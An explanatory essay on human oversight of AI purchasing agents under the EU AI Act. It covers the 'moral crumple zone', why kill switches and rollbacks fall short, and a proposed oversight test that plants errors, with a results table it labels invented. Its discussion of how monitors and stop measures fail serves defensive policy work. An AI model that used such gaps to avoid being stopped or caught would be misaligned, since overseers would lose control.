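The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the second position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light went out when the plant's equipment signalled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators took much of the blame for misreading the situation,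 even though their instruments were misleading.

Suppose a manufacturer assigns one employee to supervise fifty purchasing agents, which together place 2,000 orders a day. Each order waits on her screen for an hour and then goes to the supplier unless she cancels it. She can cancel any order and stop any agent, so she has complete formal control. But a proper check against stock levels and past orders takes one minute, so in an eight-hour day she can properly check only 480 orders, about a quarter of the total.

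An agent misreads a pack size and orders 12,000 filters at $8 each instead of 1,200. The human overseer's screen shows the supplier and the price, both normal, but not how many filters the company usually buys. The order goes out, and the supplier doesn't accept returns. The company has spent $86,400 on filters it doesn't need, and its records show that the overseer had the order in front of her for an hour.

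She had the power to prevent the loss but lacked the time and knowledge to use it. The operations director had decided on fifty agents, the vendor had designed the screen, and somebody else had agreed to a contract that didn't allow returns. She couldn't change any of that. If investigators ask only who could have cancelled the order, the answer will still be her.

The AI Act's oversight duties probably wouldn't apply to her case, because purchasing isn't one of the high-risk uses. If they did, she could argue that 14 seconds per order is not the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires, but the Act doesn't specify how much support is necessary. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that companies often assume an organisational chart proves they have assigned oversight properly, and her name would be on her company's chart.

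An audit of the kind Singapore suggests would reveal the short response times of an overseer who supervises fifty agents. But IMDA also suggests looking for overseers whose decisions differ from the norm, and hers will look normal if her colleagues each supervise fifty agents too. A manager could also blame her for the short times and tell her to concentrate harder.

It would be better to hold whoever sets the workload accountable for it. IMDA describes a similar arrangement at the consultancy PwC Singapore, where agents draft internal reports. Staff review the drafts, but a separate "use case owner" remains accountable for ensuring suitable oversight. At the manufacturer, the operations director would have this role. She would then have a reason to reduce the number of agents per person and, unlike the employee, the power to do it.

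### Stop buttons and rollbacks in law

Article 14 depends on an overseer being able to stop a system safely and reverse its output. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that either will always be possible with agents. An automatic kill switch needs a trigger specified in advance, and an agent in a new situation may do harm that no trigger covers. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none.

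Both problems arise easily with the purchasing agents. A switch that stops any agent after it spends $100,000 in a day would not be triggered by sixty $1,500 orders for parts nobody needs. The employee can press a stop button before that limit is reached, but she first has to notice the orders. Restoring yesterday's purchasing database would erase the company's record of the orders, but the suppliers would still expect payment.

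The objection is strongest when an agent's actions take effect immediately. If orders wait for an hour, stopping the agent can also cancel any still pending, which gives the company a safe state to return to. Providers can often create such a state by delaying actions, but Article 14 requires them to build oversight measures into the system only "when technically feasible", so whether they must add a delay is open to dispute.

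Providers may also lack the information they need. Many agents run on another company's model, and Gardhouse and colleagues say the Act doesn't require the model's developer to disclose enough for hands-on oversight. The voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models lists loss of control as a risk they must assess, but it offers no specific measures for agents, such as model-level emergency stops.

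### What a test of oversight could require

Mitchell and colleagues note that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats Article 14's list as something to test. European standards bodies were due to finish their standards for high-risk systems in the last quarter of 2026. These standards could, in principle, require a test with real overseers, since the law already uses the word "effectively".

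Such a test could plant known errors, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and measure how many the overseers catch. For the purchasing agents, the software would insert wrong orders and withdraw them before they reached a supplier. The manufacturer would repeat the test with different numbers of agents per overseer. The results below are invented.

| Agents per overseer | Time per order | Planted errors noticed | Noticed in time to cancel |
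|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 144 seconds | 47 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| 10 | 72 seconds | 45 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| 25 | 29 seconds | 41 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| 50 | 14 seconds | 12 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

If the rule required overseers to stop 80% of errors in time, the limit would be ten agents per person. With 25 agents, overseers still notice 82% of errors, but many only after the order has gone out. A limit set this way depends on the errors people catch in time, whereas fan-out measures only how many machines they keep busy. A poor result with fifty agents would also count against the company's staffing rather than the employee.

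The test needs a limit on false alarms, because an overseer could catch every error by cancelling every order. It should also include a stop drill that measures how long the agents and all their helpers take to stop and checks whether anyone can restore what they changed.

Planted errors have to be rare, because people who keep finding mistakes stay alert. If one order in 400 contains a planted error, a test with 50 of them requires 20,000 orders, which takes one person with ten agents 50 working days. If that person catches 42 of the 50, the true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. A large company could pool results from several overseers, but a small one might need its vendor to run the test. The vendor's overseers would have to resemble the small company's staff in skill and workload.

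In their work on military agents, Richard and colleagues describe a useful structure for such evidence called an assurance case. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that the evidence applies to the system in actual use. Here the claim might be that a trained buyer with ten agents stops 80% of wrong orders in time. The argument would have to include reasons why the planted errors resemble real ones. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices but didn't assess whether people can supervise the systems, because that requires experiments with human subjects, which were outside the review's scope.

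They also recommend specifying the conditions under which evidence expires, since an agent that accumulates memory can change without an announced update. For the purchasing agents, those conditions could include a new model, a redesigned screen or an eleventh agent. After any of these changes, the manufacturer would have to repeat the test rather than rely on the old result.
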